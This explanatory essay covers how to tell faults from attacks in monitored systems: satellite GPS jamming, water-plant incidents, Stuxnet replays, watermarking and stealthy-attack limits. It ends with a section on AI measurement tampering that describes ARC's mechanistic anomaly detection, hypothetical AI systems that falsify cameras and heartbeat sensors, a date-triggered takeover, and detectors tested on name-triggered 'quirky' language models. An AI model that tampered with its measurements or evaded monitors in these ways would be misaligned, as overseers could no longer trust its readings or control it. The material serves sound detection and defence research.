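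The form of the signal slightly favours Bowden's view. Universe Magazine's *Russian satellites may jam GPS signals over Europe* reports his observation that jamming usually resembles random noise, while this signal has a distinct structure. Clements and colleagues also found a pattern near L1 that repeats every 12 microseconds. Communication signals often repeat because repetition helps a receiver lock on. But a jammer can also repeat a waveform, and nobody has publicly decoded a message.

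Another argument concerns motive. Pavel Podvig, who runs a project that monitors Russia's nuclear forces, told reporters that he would be very surprised if Russia used these satellites for jamming, because EKS is its only known early-warning system. Jamming from them would give an opponent a reason to attack satellites that Russia can't do without. The objection is sensible, but governments do sometimes take such risks.

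The harm the bursts caused does little to show whether they were intentional. According to The Insider, they had no serious consequences, since most devices can fall back on another signal or their last known position for a few seconds. Either a cautious weapons test or a side effect that nobody cared about could have this result.

Official sources have not publicly settled the matter. The Radionavigation Lab's *Russian Satellites Caught Jamming GPS in Europe* (2026), a statement from Humphreys' own laboratory, cites confirmation by US Air Force officials. The underlying report is narrower. According to Sky News' *Russian satellites have been causing GPS disruption across Europe, scientists claim* (2026), an anonymous person familiar with an Air Force briefing told *The New York Times* that the Russian satellites were responsible but did not specify the intent. The European Union has also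 investigated, but the details are classified. In November 2026, RNTF's *Caught in the Act; Russia Jamming GPS from Space* (2026) still called the interference "apparently intentional".

On the public evidence, jamming tests seem somewhat more likely than messages, mainly because of the frequencies. But as in telling a fault from an attack, the answer depends on how probable each explanation was to begin with, and more recordings of the same bursts would hardly change that. A decoded message, a Russian planning document, or a burst in the middle of the GPS band during a military operation would help far more.

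### Illinois and Oldsmar

In 2011, a state report blamed a Russian intruder for a broken pump in Illinois. The case shows how an investigation can go wrong when it infers intent directly from an anomaly. The login from a Russian internet address was real, but *Wired* traced it to a contractor who worked on the district's control system. He had logged in during a family holiday in Russia in June, about five months before the pump failed, because a colleague had asked him to look at some data.

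The pump's readings contained no information about who had logged in or why. The log listed the contractor's user name beside the address, so a phone call to the contractor could have cleared this up before the report went out.

A similar alarm came from Oldsmar, Florida, in February 2021. An operator at the water plant reported that the cursor on his screen had moved by itself and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used in small amounts to control acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He quickly restored the old value. The county sheriff announced a computer intrusion three days later, and federal agencies sent other water plants a warning that described unauthorised access.

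In 2023, Oldsmar's former city manager gave a different account, saying that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the employee who raised the alarm had probably changed the setting himself by accident. The FBI told reporters that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion.

The setting of 11,100 was clearly anomalous, and a person very probably entered it. Whether that person was inside or outside the plant is crucial to the question of harm, but the recorded setting would be the same either way. The evidence against an attack came from examining the computers and the people who used them. That evidence is thinner than in the Illinois case, because the public has only a former official's recollection and a brief statement. The FBI was "unable to confirm" an attack, which doesn't mean that it proved an accident.

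### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity within seconds. Some politicians suspected a cyberattack the same day, and a Spanish judge soon opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. The suspicion was understandable because a sudden failure across two countries looks co-ordinated, as do simultaneous alarms at 58 navigation stations.

But a power grid connects its parts physically, so a disturbance can spread through it without co-ordination. The expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded in its final report in 2026 that a cascade of excessive voltages had brought down the system. High voltage made generators disconnect to prevent damage. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, which made more generators disconnect. The panel blamed several interacting weaknesses, including gaps in how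 operators and power plants controlled the voltage.

Sensor data was much more useful here than in Illinois or Oldsmar. Recordings from across the grid let the experts put the disconnections in order and explain how one led to the next. But even a complete physical explanation may not rule out that someone deliberately started the chain or disabled a safeguard. The Spanish government's own inquiry, which reported in June 2025, therefore also examined the computer systems involved and found no evidence of a cyberattack.

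| Case | Did people cause it? | Did they mean harm? | Where the main evidence came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite bursts | Almost certainly | Disputed | Sensor data for the source; no decisive public evidence on the purpose |
| Illinois pump | No evidence of an intruder | No evidence of it | Interviews, logs and inspection |
| Oldsmar setting | Very probably | Probably not | The FBI's investigation, as others described it |
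| Iberian blackout | Partly, through poor voltage control | No evidence of it | Grid recordings for the mechanism; computer checks for the absence of an attack |

Three cases of mistaken or unsupported suspicion can't show how often suspected attacks turn out to be accidents. These cases are well known because the first explanation failed, and investigators may never publish the cases in which an early suspicion of sabotage proved correct.

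## Defences that rely on what the attacker cannot know or reach

An investigation can take months, and by then the damage is done. When false readings fit the model perfectly, better analysis of them will not expose the manipulation any sooner. The operator needs something beyond those readings, such as a secret, a sensor the attacker cannot reach, or a plant that can tolerate some false data.

### Stuxnet and replayed recordings

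An attacker can easily produce readings that look healthy by recording genuine ones and playing them back. Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, did this in one of its two attacks. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed, and too much gas pressure strains their rotors. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the software sat inside the controllers that protected the centrifuges, between the electrical inputs and the plant's own program. The software recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds, then played them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The control-room screens showed the recording. The plant's program kept running on the false values, but its commands no longer had any effect.

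Langner found that Stuxnet's later and better-known attack, which changed the speed of the rotors, replayed nothing, although many accounts attribute the replay to it. Instead, it suspended the plant's program, so the controller's memory kept the last speed from before the attack. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen value would have looked right on any screen. It remains unclear how much damage either attack did, because nobody has published how many controllers were infected.

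Software that compared the readings with earlier ones could have detected the 21-second loop, because real noise almost never repeats itself exactly over a long stretch. A recording that lasts for days is much harder to detect this way.

A residual test may not detect a replay either. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) distinguishes a stable case from an unstable one. In the stable case, the software's estimates gradually return to those it made when the replayed readings were first recorded. The residuals then match the original, normal ones, so the detector raises alarms only at its usual false-alarm rate. In the unstable case, the gap between the new and old estimates keeps growing until the detector catches the replay.

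### A secret signal in the commands

The operator can expose replays in the stable case by adding a small random signal to the commands and checking that its effect appears in the readings. A replayed recording contains the effects of an old random signal, which do not match those of the new one. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, trace this method, called physical watermarking, to work by Mo and Sinopoli in 2009.

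For example, suppose changing a pump command by one unit changes the next reading by one unit, and the reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. At each step, the software adds a random signal to the command, either +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. It then subtracts the reading it would have expected without the signal from the actual reading, multiplies the difference by the signal, and adds the result to a running total.

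If the readings are genuine, each step adds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, to the total on average. The noise gives the total a standard deviation of 0.2√n after n steps. The expected total, in standard deviations, is therefore

0.04n / (0.2√n) = 0.2√n

The expected total reaches three times its standard deviation after 225 steps, when the expected total is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. If the readings are a replay, the expected total is zero. With a signal of size 0.4, the operator needs only about 56 steps to reach the same ratio.

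Three standard deviations are not enough for a reliable alarm. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the total after 225 steps is below 4.5, about 7% of genuine stretches cause false alarms and about 7% of replays go undetected. After 900 steps, with the threshold again set halfway, both rates fall to about 0.1%.

The larger signal also disturbs the plant more. A signal of size 0.2 adds 4% to the variance of the readings, and one of size 0.4 adds 16%. Detecting a replay in a quarter of the time therefore takes four times as much added variance. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, describe this trade-off as improving detection by giving up some control performance. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear systems and also concludes that some loss of performance is inevitable.

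Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a replay attack on four water tanks fed by two pumps. In one test, the watermark raised the control cost, which combines errors in the water levels with pump effort, by 30%. This does not mean that the plant became 30% more expensive to run, but the operator has to accept the higher control cost every day, even though a replay attack may never come.

### Attackers who get past the watermark

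An attacker who can read the commands can simulate the plant's response to them, including the watermark's effect. Weerakkody and colleagues therefore require that commands to at least some of the actuators be hidden from the attacker, for instance by encryption. The random numbers used for the watermark must also be hard to predict. If the software uses a simple generator, an insider with a model of the plant and a record of its past behaviour could work out the generator's settings and predict every later signal.

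A watermark also does little against someone who adds false amounts to genuine readings, because these still contain the response to the latest signal.

A missing response to the random signal does not prove a replay, since a stuck pump does not respond to any command. A leak is easier to tell from a replay, because the pump still responds to the signal while the tank loses water.

To catch attackers who know the plant's equations, Weerakkody and colleagues propose attaching a device whose behaviour changes according to a secret sequence. It could be a circuit with variable resistors that responds to the state of a generator. The operator knows the sequence and can predict the device's output. An attacker who falsifies the ordinary readings must also falsify this output, but does not know what it should be.

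They added such a device to the simulated tanks. The attacker altered the pump voltage and subtracted the effect from all the readings. An attacker who knew the secret sequence could change the water levels substantially without detection, but one who knew only its general statistics was easily detected, even when changing the voltage by 0.2 or 0.3 volts. These are simulations, and the device would need extra sensors, so the result mainly shows that the idea works in principle.

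A defence can also rely on a secret that the attacker could work out. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, guarantee low error rates for a detector without assuming a particular pattern of attack. The attacker may know the plant's equations, its readings and the detection method, but not the rule that turns readings into commands. The guarantee also requires that the actuators are not compromised, the attacks are intermittent and the false changes are larger than a certain minimum. The secrecy of the rule is probably the weakest of these assumptions, because someone who knows the equations and watches the readings for long enough can often estimate how the plant responds under control and work backwards to the rule.

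### What signed readings prove

Cryptography can protect the data link against tampering and replays without disturbing the plant. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading and the time, and sends the code with the reading. The receiver has the same key and repeats the calculation. If someone has changed the reading on the way, the codes will not match. They will not match for a replayed reading either, because its code was calculated with an earlier time.

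A valid code proves that something with the key sent this reading at about this time, but not that the reading is true. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of someone who heats a temperature sensor. The sensor measures the warm air correctly and signs the result. If someone did heat the thermometer at the Paris airport, a signature would have confirmed that the instrument measured 21.9 °C.

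Signatures on the network would not have helped much at Natanz either, because the malicious code was inside the controllers. Langner also thinks, though he is not certain, that the code altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal. A device altered in this way would sign false readings. Attackers can also steal keys. The later version of Stuxnet carried stolen digital certificates, so Windows accepted it as legitimate driver software.

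### Authentication on Galileo

A satellite navigation receiver needs each satellite's position and the time its signal took to arrive. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data in a navigation message. The receiver finds the travel time by matching the signal against a known code.

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, authenticates its navigation message through a free service called OSNMA. The receiver uses special fields in the message to check that the data are authentic. According to the European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025), the service became operational on 24 July 2025. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from EUSPA, the EU agency that provides the service, describes it as the first of its kind with global coverage. Inside GNSS (2026) reported that by early 2026 the main task had become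 getting manufacturers to use it. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) announces plans to cover more of Galileo's data and the navigation messages of GPS.

OSNMA makes it hard to forge a navigation message, but it does not directly authenticate the signal's travel time. If someone rebroadcasts a genuine signal one microsecond late, the message is still authentic, but the measured distance is about 300 metres too long.

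A second service, the Signal Authentication Service, protects the distance measurement more directly. Galileo encrypts the code on one of its signals, E6-C, so that a forger cannot generate it in advance. Receivers get files containing stretches of the code, but can unlock these files only with keys that OSNMA releases later. A receiver can record the signal, wait for the key and then check whether the recording contains the right code, so it does not have to store a secret that someone might extract.

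The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) dates the first tests with encrypted signals to 3 December 2025 and gives 2026 as the target for encrypting E6-C on every satellite. Even then, a delayed copy of the whole signal would contain the right code, and a receiver would need a good clock of its own or another source of position to notice the delay. Neither service prevents jamming.

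### Outvoting false sensors

An operator who cannot keep a secret may still have sensors that the attacker cannot reach. Suppose several gauges measure the depth of the same tank, and an attacker controls at most s of them. If there are 2s + 1 gauges, at least s + 1 are outside the attacker's control, and these form a majority. The attacker can force a tie if there are only 2s gauges. For example, if two gauges read 2.00 m and two read 2.20 m, either pair could be false.

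Noise makes honest gauges differ slightly, so the operator takes the median. If three honest gauges read 1.99, 2.00 and 2.02 m and two false ones both read 2.20 m, the median is 2.02 m. When at most s of 2s + 1 gauges are false, they are too few to push the median outside the range of the honest readings.

Most plants have sensors that measure different things, so a simple vote is impossible. Weerakkody and colleagues cite a more general rule for systems without noise. To identify any q false sensors, the operator must be able to work out the system's state after removing any 2q sensors.

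The number is 2q because there may be two competing explanations, each attributing the false readings to a different group of q sensors. Both take the readings from the remaining sensors as genuine. If those readings determine the state, they can be used to tell which explanation is correct. Otherwise both explanations can fit. This is why the three meters on the power line could reveal a single false reading but not which meter had sent it. Removing two meters leaves one reading, which is not enough to determine two unknown angles.

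### Choosing which sensors to protect

An operator needs fewer sensors to rule out stealthy injection if it knows which ones are honest. As in the 14-bus grid, the protected meters must determine the whole state on their own. Otherwise, an attacker who controls all the other meters can still find a stealthy change. In the 300-bus grid that Liu and colleagues studied, the operator would have to protect about 300 of the 1,122 meters. The choice of meters also matters, because a hundred protected meters around one substation may repeat the same information and leave a distant part of the grid exposed.

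An operator who cannot protect every sensor can secure the quantities that matter most. If a protected meter reads the flow on an important line directly, a stealthy attacker cannot falsify the estimate of that flow, even though the estimated voltage angles at both ends may be wrong. An attacker can still heat a protected thermometer or otherwise tamper with what a sensor measures, so protection has to include the sensor's surroundings.

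### Sensors with a common weakness

Five gauges can withstand two false ones only if the attacker cannot reach a third. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each gauge, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of taking over at least three is about 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that all five accept software updates from the same supplier, and that the attacker has a 0.1% chance of breaking into the supplier's server. The chance of the attacker controlling a majority is then at least 1 in 1,000, about a hundred times as high.

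The operator should therefore count independent groups of sensors. If three of the five gauges are on one network, a single break-in gives the attacker a majority. If the gauges are split two, two and one across three networks, any single break-in leaves at least three uncompromised. To survive s break-ins, the operator needs at least 2s + 1 separate groups, and any s groups together must contain fewer than half the gauges.

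The groups also must not share a weakness that an attacker could use against all of them. Gauges on three networks are not independent if they run the same faulty software, use the same password or stand close enough for one heater to warm them all. Langner notes that the attackers at Natanz could use one tactic against several sets of pressure sensors because the sets used the same products and logic. Ahmed and colleagues likewise caution that redundant sensors help only if the attacker does not reach all of them at once.

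### Noise as a fingerprint

Two sensors of the same model do not have exactly the same noise. If an attacker replaces a sensor's readings with invented ones, the average may be right while the small fluctuations are wrong. Researchers have tried to identify sensors by these fluctuations. Their software calculates features of the residuals, such as how they vary over time and at different frequencies, and trains a classifier to recognise the combination of sensor and process.

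An abstract published by CPS-VO, an online library for research on computer-controlled physical systems, reports tests of a classifier on two research water plants. The classifier identified many of the sensors with more than 90% accuracy. It also detected attacks designed never to trigger an alarm from the usual statistical tests. Such an attack can keep each residual just under the threshold, but the series of residuals does not resemble the sensor's natural noise.

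An accuracy of 90% is too low for an alarm on its own. If the software checked a sensor once a minute and was wrong 10% of the time, it would make 144 mistakes a day. The operator could combine many checks, but the response would be slower.

A more basic limit is that a fingerprint identifies only where the fluctuations came from. An attacker who adds a steady 20 cm to the genuine readings leaves the fluctuations intact. Replayed recordings and readings from a heated thermometer also contain the sensor's own noise. Fingerprints are therefore most useful against invented data. A watermark helps with replays, so the two methods make a reasonable pair.

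### How far a stealthy attacker can go

None of these defences covers every attacker, so an operator should also ask how much damage an attacker could do without setting off an alarm. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an adaptive attacker who knows the plant's model and always stays below the threshold. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so they compare detectors by how fast the attacker can push a quantity away from its true value and by the average time between false alarms.

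A per-reading test compares each residual with a threshold τ, so the attacker can pass it by reporting a value that differs from the forecast by exactly τ. If the next forecast starts from the false reading, the attacker can add another τ, and so on.

A cumulative-sum test also remembers earlier residuals. It updates a score S at each step by the rule

new S = max(0, S + |r| − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds its threshold. Here |r| is the size of the residual, and δ is an allowance slightly larger than the average size of a normal residual. In normal operation S keeps falling back towards zero, but a run of fairly large residuals makes it climb. The attacker can use up the threshold once. After that, each false step can be no larger than δ.

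For example, suppose the normal residuals of a tank gauge follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so that their average size is 0.8 cm. The table compares three tests, each set to give roughly one false alarm in 400 readings. The last one is a common variant that keeps separate totals for positive and negative residuals. Ordinary noise then largely cancels, which permits a smaller allowance. The figures show the largest undetected error, if the scores start at zero:

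| Readings since the attack began | Per-reading test, threshold 3 cm | Cumulative sum of sizes, threshold 4 cm, allowance 1 cm | Separate sums for each direction, threshold 4.8 cm, allowance 0.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cm | 5 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 10 | 30 cm | 14 cm | 9.8 cm |
| 60 | 180 cm | 64 cm | 34.8 cm |

The cumulative tests allow a larger first jump but a much slower drift. An operator could run one of them alongside a per-reading test to limit both, though this would cause slightly more false alarms. None of the tests limits the total error, which grows for as long as the attack lasts.

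### Water levels and acidity

Urbina and colleagues tried this on a room-sized water treatment plant. One tank's inlet closes when the gauge reads 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so the attacker has to hide a 0.3 m rise. With a per-reading test, stealthy attacks could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. With a cumulative-sum test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill.

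That is still more than eight false alarms a day for one tank. The estimate is also rough, because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms at that rate. But the cumulative test had a large advantage, supported by both the arithmetic and the experiment. Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues reviewed used per-reading tests.

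A more detailed forecast can also delay the attacker longer. In another part of the plant, a pump adds acid to the water, and a pH below 5 damages the filters. The attacker falsified the pH reading so that the pump kept running. Bringing the pH below 5 without detection took more than five minutes with the most detailed of three forecasting models and less than three minutes with the simplest, but no model prevented it indefinitely.

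### Designing for the worst undetected error

An operator can turn these limits into a design rule. In the poster *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues state the goal as setting thresholds that prevent undetected safety violations with as few false alarms as possible.

The tank gauge in the table takes one reading a minute, and the tank has a safety margin of 30 cm. A stealthy attacker can use up the margin in 10 minutes against the per-reading test, 26 minutes against the cumulative sum of sizes and about 50 minutes against the separate sums. Someone who checks the depth with a measuring stick every 45 minutes would therefore catch the attack in time only with the last test. If checking that often is too much work, the operator can raise the tank's walls, fit a slower pump or improve the forecast.

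This approach is attractive where faults and attacks are hard to tell apart, because the operator doesn't need to know who or what caused the error. A worn gauge that drifts by less than half a centimetre per reading may go undetected by the same test, but the same margin and inspections limit the harm.

But the calculation assumes that the attacker controls only the gauge. If the attacker also opens a second inlet and reports an ordinary depth while the tank fills, the threshold does not limit the real depth.

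A safeguard that does not use the readings still works in that case. An overflow pipe drains any water above a fixed height whatever the gauge reads, as long as it can carry the water away fast enough. The exhaust valves at Natanz were meant to relieve excess pressure, but they opened only when the pressure readings were too high, so falsifying those readings disabled this safeguard as well.

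## AI systems that can affect their own measurements

Any manipulator in the cases so far was a person, but false readings can also come from the system that the sensors monitor. An AI system trained to achieve good readings, or used to choose plans that lead to them, may produce those readings without the outcome they are supposed to measure. Researchers call this measurement tampering.

An AI system can choose actions that falsify its own measurements even if nobody wants false readings. Suppose software generates random plans for guarding a valuable object and accepts the first one for which a model predicts that the cameras will still show the object. One plan in 100 keeps the object safe, and one in 10,000 lets a thief take it while the cameras show a false picture. About 1% of accepted plans then result in theft. If cleverer thieves reduce the share of plans that keep the object safe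 to one in 100,000, ten out of every eleven accepted plans do.

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, warns that an AI system may corrupt a measurement wherever that is easier than doing the task. Environmental noise would hardly ever produce convincing false readings, but a search that rejects every plan without good readings can find a plan that does. The operator therefore has to treat the result of the search much like data from an adaptive attacker.

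### A diamond in a vault

Paul Christiano used an example to explain the problem in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally about the world. In the example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault. The operator wants to know whether the diamond will stay there, but has a machine-learning model that predicts only what the cameras will record over the next hour.

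A random camera fault would almost never produce footage of a diamond, because millions of pixels would have to form the right picture, cameras at different angles would have to agree, and the object would have to look the same from one moment to the next. Random faults are therefore easy to notice. But a robber who puts a fake diamond in the vault, or feeds a false picture to the cameras, is deliberately trying to produce such consistent footage.

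An outlier test cannot detect false footage that looks the same as genuine footage, just as a residual test cannot flag false meter readings that fit the measurement model perfectly.

The diamond stands for people's safety. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, described an extreme scenario in a podcast interview with Filan (2023), in which an AI system kills everyone and falsifies every camera and heartbeat sensor so that the readings still show healthy people.

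### Checking the reason for a good reading

ARC's proposed solution is mechanistic anomaly detection, which examines the model's internal calculation instead of the footage. It has three steps:

1. Engineers collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there.
2. They find an explanation of how the model's calculation leads it to predict a visible diamond in those cases. ARC calls this the normal reason.
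3. When the model predicts a visible diamond in a new case, software checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, an alarm goes off.

Suppose the model simulates the physics of the vault. The picture normally stays steady because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If the model predicts that a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames, it still predicts a steady picture. But the picture is now steady because the robber made the fake look like the original, so the normal explanation no longer applies.

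ARC argues that this holds even for a perfect copy. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances aren't strong enough to move them, whereas in the robbery a very large disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

In mathematical terms, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's prediction in case x, such as how strongly it expects the diamond to appear. E[f] is the average over the trusted cases, and x* is the new case. The aim is to split the difference into two parts:

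f(x*) − E[f] = (part due to the normal reasons) + (part due to new reasons)

A large second part indicates a mechanistic anomaly. Calculating it requires a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have in 2022.

Ordinary anomaly detection asks whether the data are unusual, so the two approaches can disagree in both directions:

| Case | Test for unusual data | Test for an unusual reason |
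|---|---|---|
| Software that has learned to add receives larger numbers than ever before | Alarm | No alarm, if it adds them in the usual way |
| An ordinary-looking input contains a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave | Possibly no alarm | Alarm |
| The model predicts perfect footage because it expects a robber to fake it | No alarm | Alarm |

The last row holds only if the model's calculation includes the robbery. If the model fails to predict the robbery, it predicts a visible diamond for the normal reason and no alarm goes off. The method therefore works better for a system that chooses plans by their predicted results than for an outside attack that the model doesn't predict.

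### A camera and a scale

Xu described how software might check the reason for sensor readings when two instruments monitor the diamond. Suppose the diamond is in the vault in half of the training cases, and a camera and a scale each report it about half the time. If their reports were unrelated, both would report the diamond in about a quarter of cases. Instead, both report it in about half, because the diamond sets off both instruments.

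The instruments also make errors. Suppose each wrongly reports a diamond in 1% of the cases where the vault is empty, independently of the other. Both then make this error together in 0.01% of those cases. An explanation that has to account for 99.9% of the variation in training can leave out this coincidence, but not the diamond.

Suppose an AI system's plan interferes with the camera and the scale separately. Each error may be of a familiar type, but the explanation does not include both occurring together. It therefore fails to account for the combined readings, and the software raises an alarm.

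A fake diamond with the right weight and appearance is harder to catch because a single object produces both instruments' readings, just as the real diamond would. To catch the swap, the explanation of the readings would also have to cover why the object in the vault now is the same one that was there before.

### Tests on language models

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues published an early set of tests in *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering* (2023). Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose describe the design in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). Each example contains a generated story, questions about it, a fallible measurement and the true answer. In the trusted examples, the measurement and the truth agree, and the aim is to detect false measurements in new examples. This comes close to the diamond problem, because a measurement can look good when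 the true outcome is bad.

Johnston and colleagues tested whether detectors could notice when a language model changed its method of answering. They trained two fairly small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on simple questions about topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The models were to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as "Bob".

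The detectors learned what was normal from trusted cases, which were the easiest quarter of the questions with only four Alice-type names. They were then tested on separating Alice-type from Bob-type prompts among the hardest quarter, with names not used in the trusted cases. This imitates a situation where people can check easy answers but need help with hard ones.

Most of the detectors used activations, the numbers that a network calculates on the way to its answer. One standard score is the Mahalanobis distance,

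distance = √[ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ]

where a is the list of activations for a new prompt, μ is their average over the trusted prompts and Σ describes how they vary together. Other detectors used attribution, an estimate of how much the answer would change if part of the network had different activations. That is closer to asking for a reason.

The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks for three of the detectors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

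| What the detector compares | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, using trusted prompts and the unlabelled test prompts | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, using trusted prompts only | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, using trusted prompts only | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The first detector has an advantage because it has access to all the test prompts before it scores any of them. An operator who wants to stop the first dangerous action can't wait to collect a set of prompts.

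These AUROCs are well above chance, but the detectors would still make many errors. If the scores of normal and anomalous prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 would catch about 43% of the anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.791 would catch about 12%.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On addition, the best detectors separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly in both models. On sentiment, the average detector was no better than chance for Mistral and hardly better for Llama, and even the best reached only 0.76 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Some of Llama's other low scores are weak evidence about the detectors, because the model had not properly learned to behave differently for Bob. But it had learned to do so on sentiment, so the detectors missed a real difference there.

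The best detector for Mistral still had an AUROC of 0.926 on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer. This supports the basic idea, because checking the answers alone would have found nothing wrong. But the detector may have responded to how the model represents a Bob-type name, not to the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues had already found this problem in an earlier version of the data with only two names. Adding more names made detection harder on nearly every task.

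Natural changes in the data may also have interfered with detection. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, a shift nobody had intended. No detector scored above 0.65 on that task with either model. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* lists shifts between trusted and normal new cases as one factor in how hard detection is.

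The attribution detectors did not consistently outperform the activation detectors. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports the same for its own attribution-based methods. So the better results in these experiments are evidence that the software can detect unusual internal activity, but weak evidence that it has identified a reason.

EleutherAI also found it relatively easy to detect adversarial examples in image classifiers, but did not test whether an attacker could evade the detectors. Carlini and Wagner's results on altered images are a good reason to run that test. Johnston and colleagues' models did not try to evade detection either; they followed a faulty rule when certain names appeared, and had no sensors to tamper with. Johnston and colleagues conclude that current methods may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better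 detectors and tests.

### False alarms from new situations

A harmless situation can also give a model new reasons for its predictions. The detector then raises false alarms on natural anomalies again, even though it no longer looks for unusual data.

Filan first worried that the method might miss an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and tries to take over from then on. The system makes the same check on day 50 as on any other day, so its mechanism may not count as new. Xu replied that the method should catch this case. If engineers train the system only up to day 40, part of the explanation for its good behaviour is that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds and an alarm goes off, even if nobody knows what the system will do next.

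But the same rule can raise a false alarm. If every trusted case comes from before 2024, a harmless check of the year also gives a new result when 2024 begins.

Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted cases, he expects a false-alarm rate of roughly one in a million, because a mechanism that operates more often would probably already have appeared among them. If the system handles one case a second, that rate would produce about one false alarm every 12 days.

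This estimate is reasonable for a single rare mechanism, but the rates add up when there are many. Suppose there are 1,000 different harmless mechanisms, each of which operates once in a million cases on average. A million trusted cases will miss each one with a probability of about 37%. The chance that the next case involves a mechanism that the trusted cases missed is then

1,000 × 0.37 × (1/1,000,000) ≈ 1 in 2,700

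That is about 32 false alarms a day. More trusted cases would reduce the number, but they would not help with a situation that no trusted case could have contained.

Filan raised several such situations in the interview. A military AI system might face its first coup, or a system that guards the diamond by building walls might suddenly have to win a game of chess to keep it. On the AI Alignment Forum, where paulfchristiano published his 2022 post, a reader named Vaniver objected that people often want AI to do things for unusual reasons. Vaniver gave the example of a search for a cancer cure, where an alarm that goes off at every new idea would stop much of the useful work.

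Xu first replies that a new situation need not involve a new mechanism. For example, a journalist who reports on an unexpected coup still observes events and describes them in the usual way. Filan answers that a general enough description of the method would also cover a system that always waits for a chance to seize power, so waiting and attacking would count as the same mechanism.

Xu's second, more specific reply is that the alarm should cover only the path from the diamond to the picture, not how the system kept the diamond safe. The diamond may be in the vault for any reason, including a brilliant game of chess, but it should appear on camera for the normal reason, because it is there.

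This would remove many false alarms, because a new plan usually doesn't change how a camera works. But some would remain. For example, if the operator installs an infrared camera, the diamond appears on screen for a new reason even though nobody has tampered with anything.

It is also unclear how to separate the two paths inside a real network. Xu considered examining only the parts that predict the footage and recognise the diamond, leaving out the part that proposes plans. Filan pointed out that engineers would have to find these parts in a trained network or build the network with separate parts. Xu agreed that this version was not particularly plausible and turned instead to the example of the camera and the scale, which relies on the link between two measurements.

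Xu agreed that the central difficulty is catching bad behaviour without also stopping good behaviour. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who worked on ARC's theory for just over a year, describes the main challenges he sees in ARC's research and why he became sceptical of its agenda.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later personal account by an ARC researcher, acknowledges that nobody has turned the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set this work aside while it studies why models perform well. "For the normal reason" is therefore still a research goal that operators can't yet use as a specification for a detector.

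### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Even a precise definition might not be enough, because two different mechanisms could produce the same result with no practical way to tell which one produced it. ARC illustrates this with the Fermat test, a quick check of whether a number n is prime. The test raises a smaller number a to the power n, divides the result by n and checks whether the remainder is a. For n = 7 and a = 2, the result is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 is not prime.

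The number 561 passes for every choice of a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It is one of the rare Carmichael numbers. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes every time if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition automatically, because its only prime factor is n itself. 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

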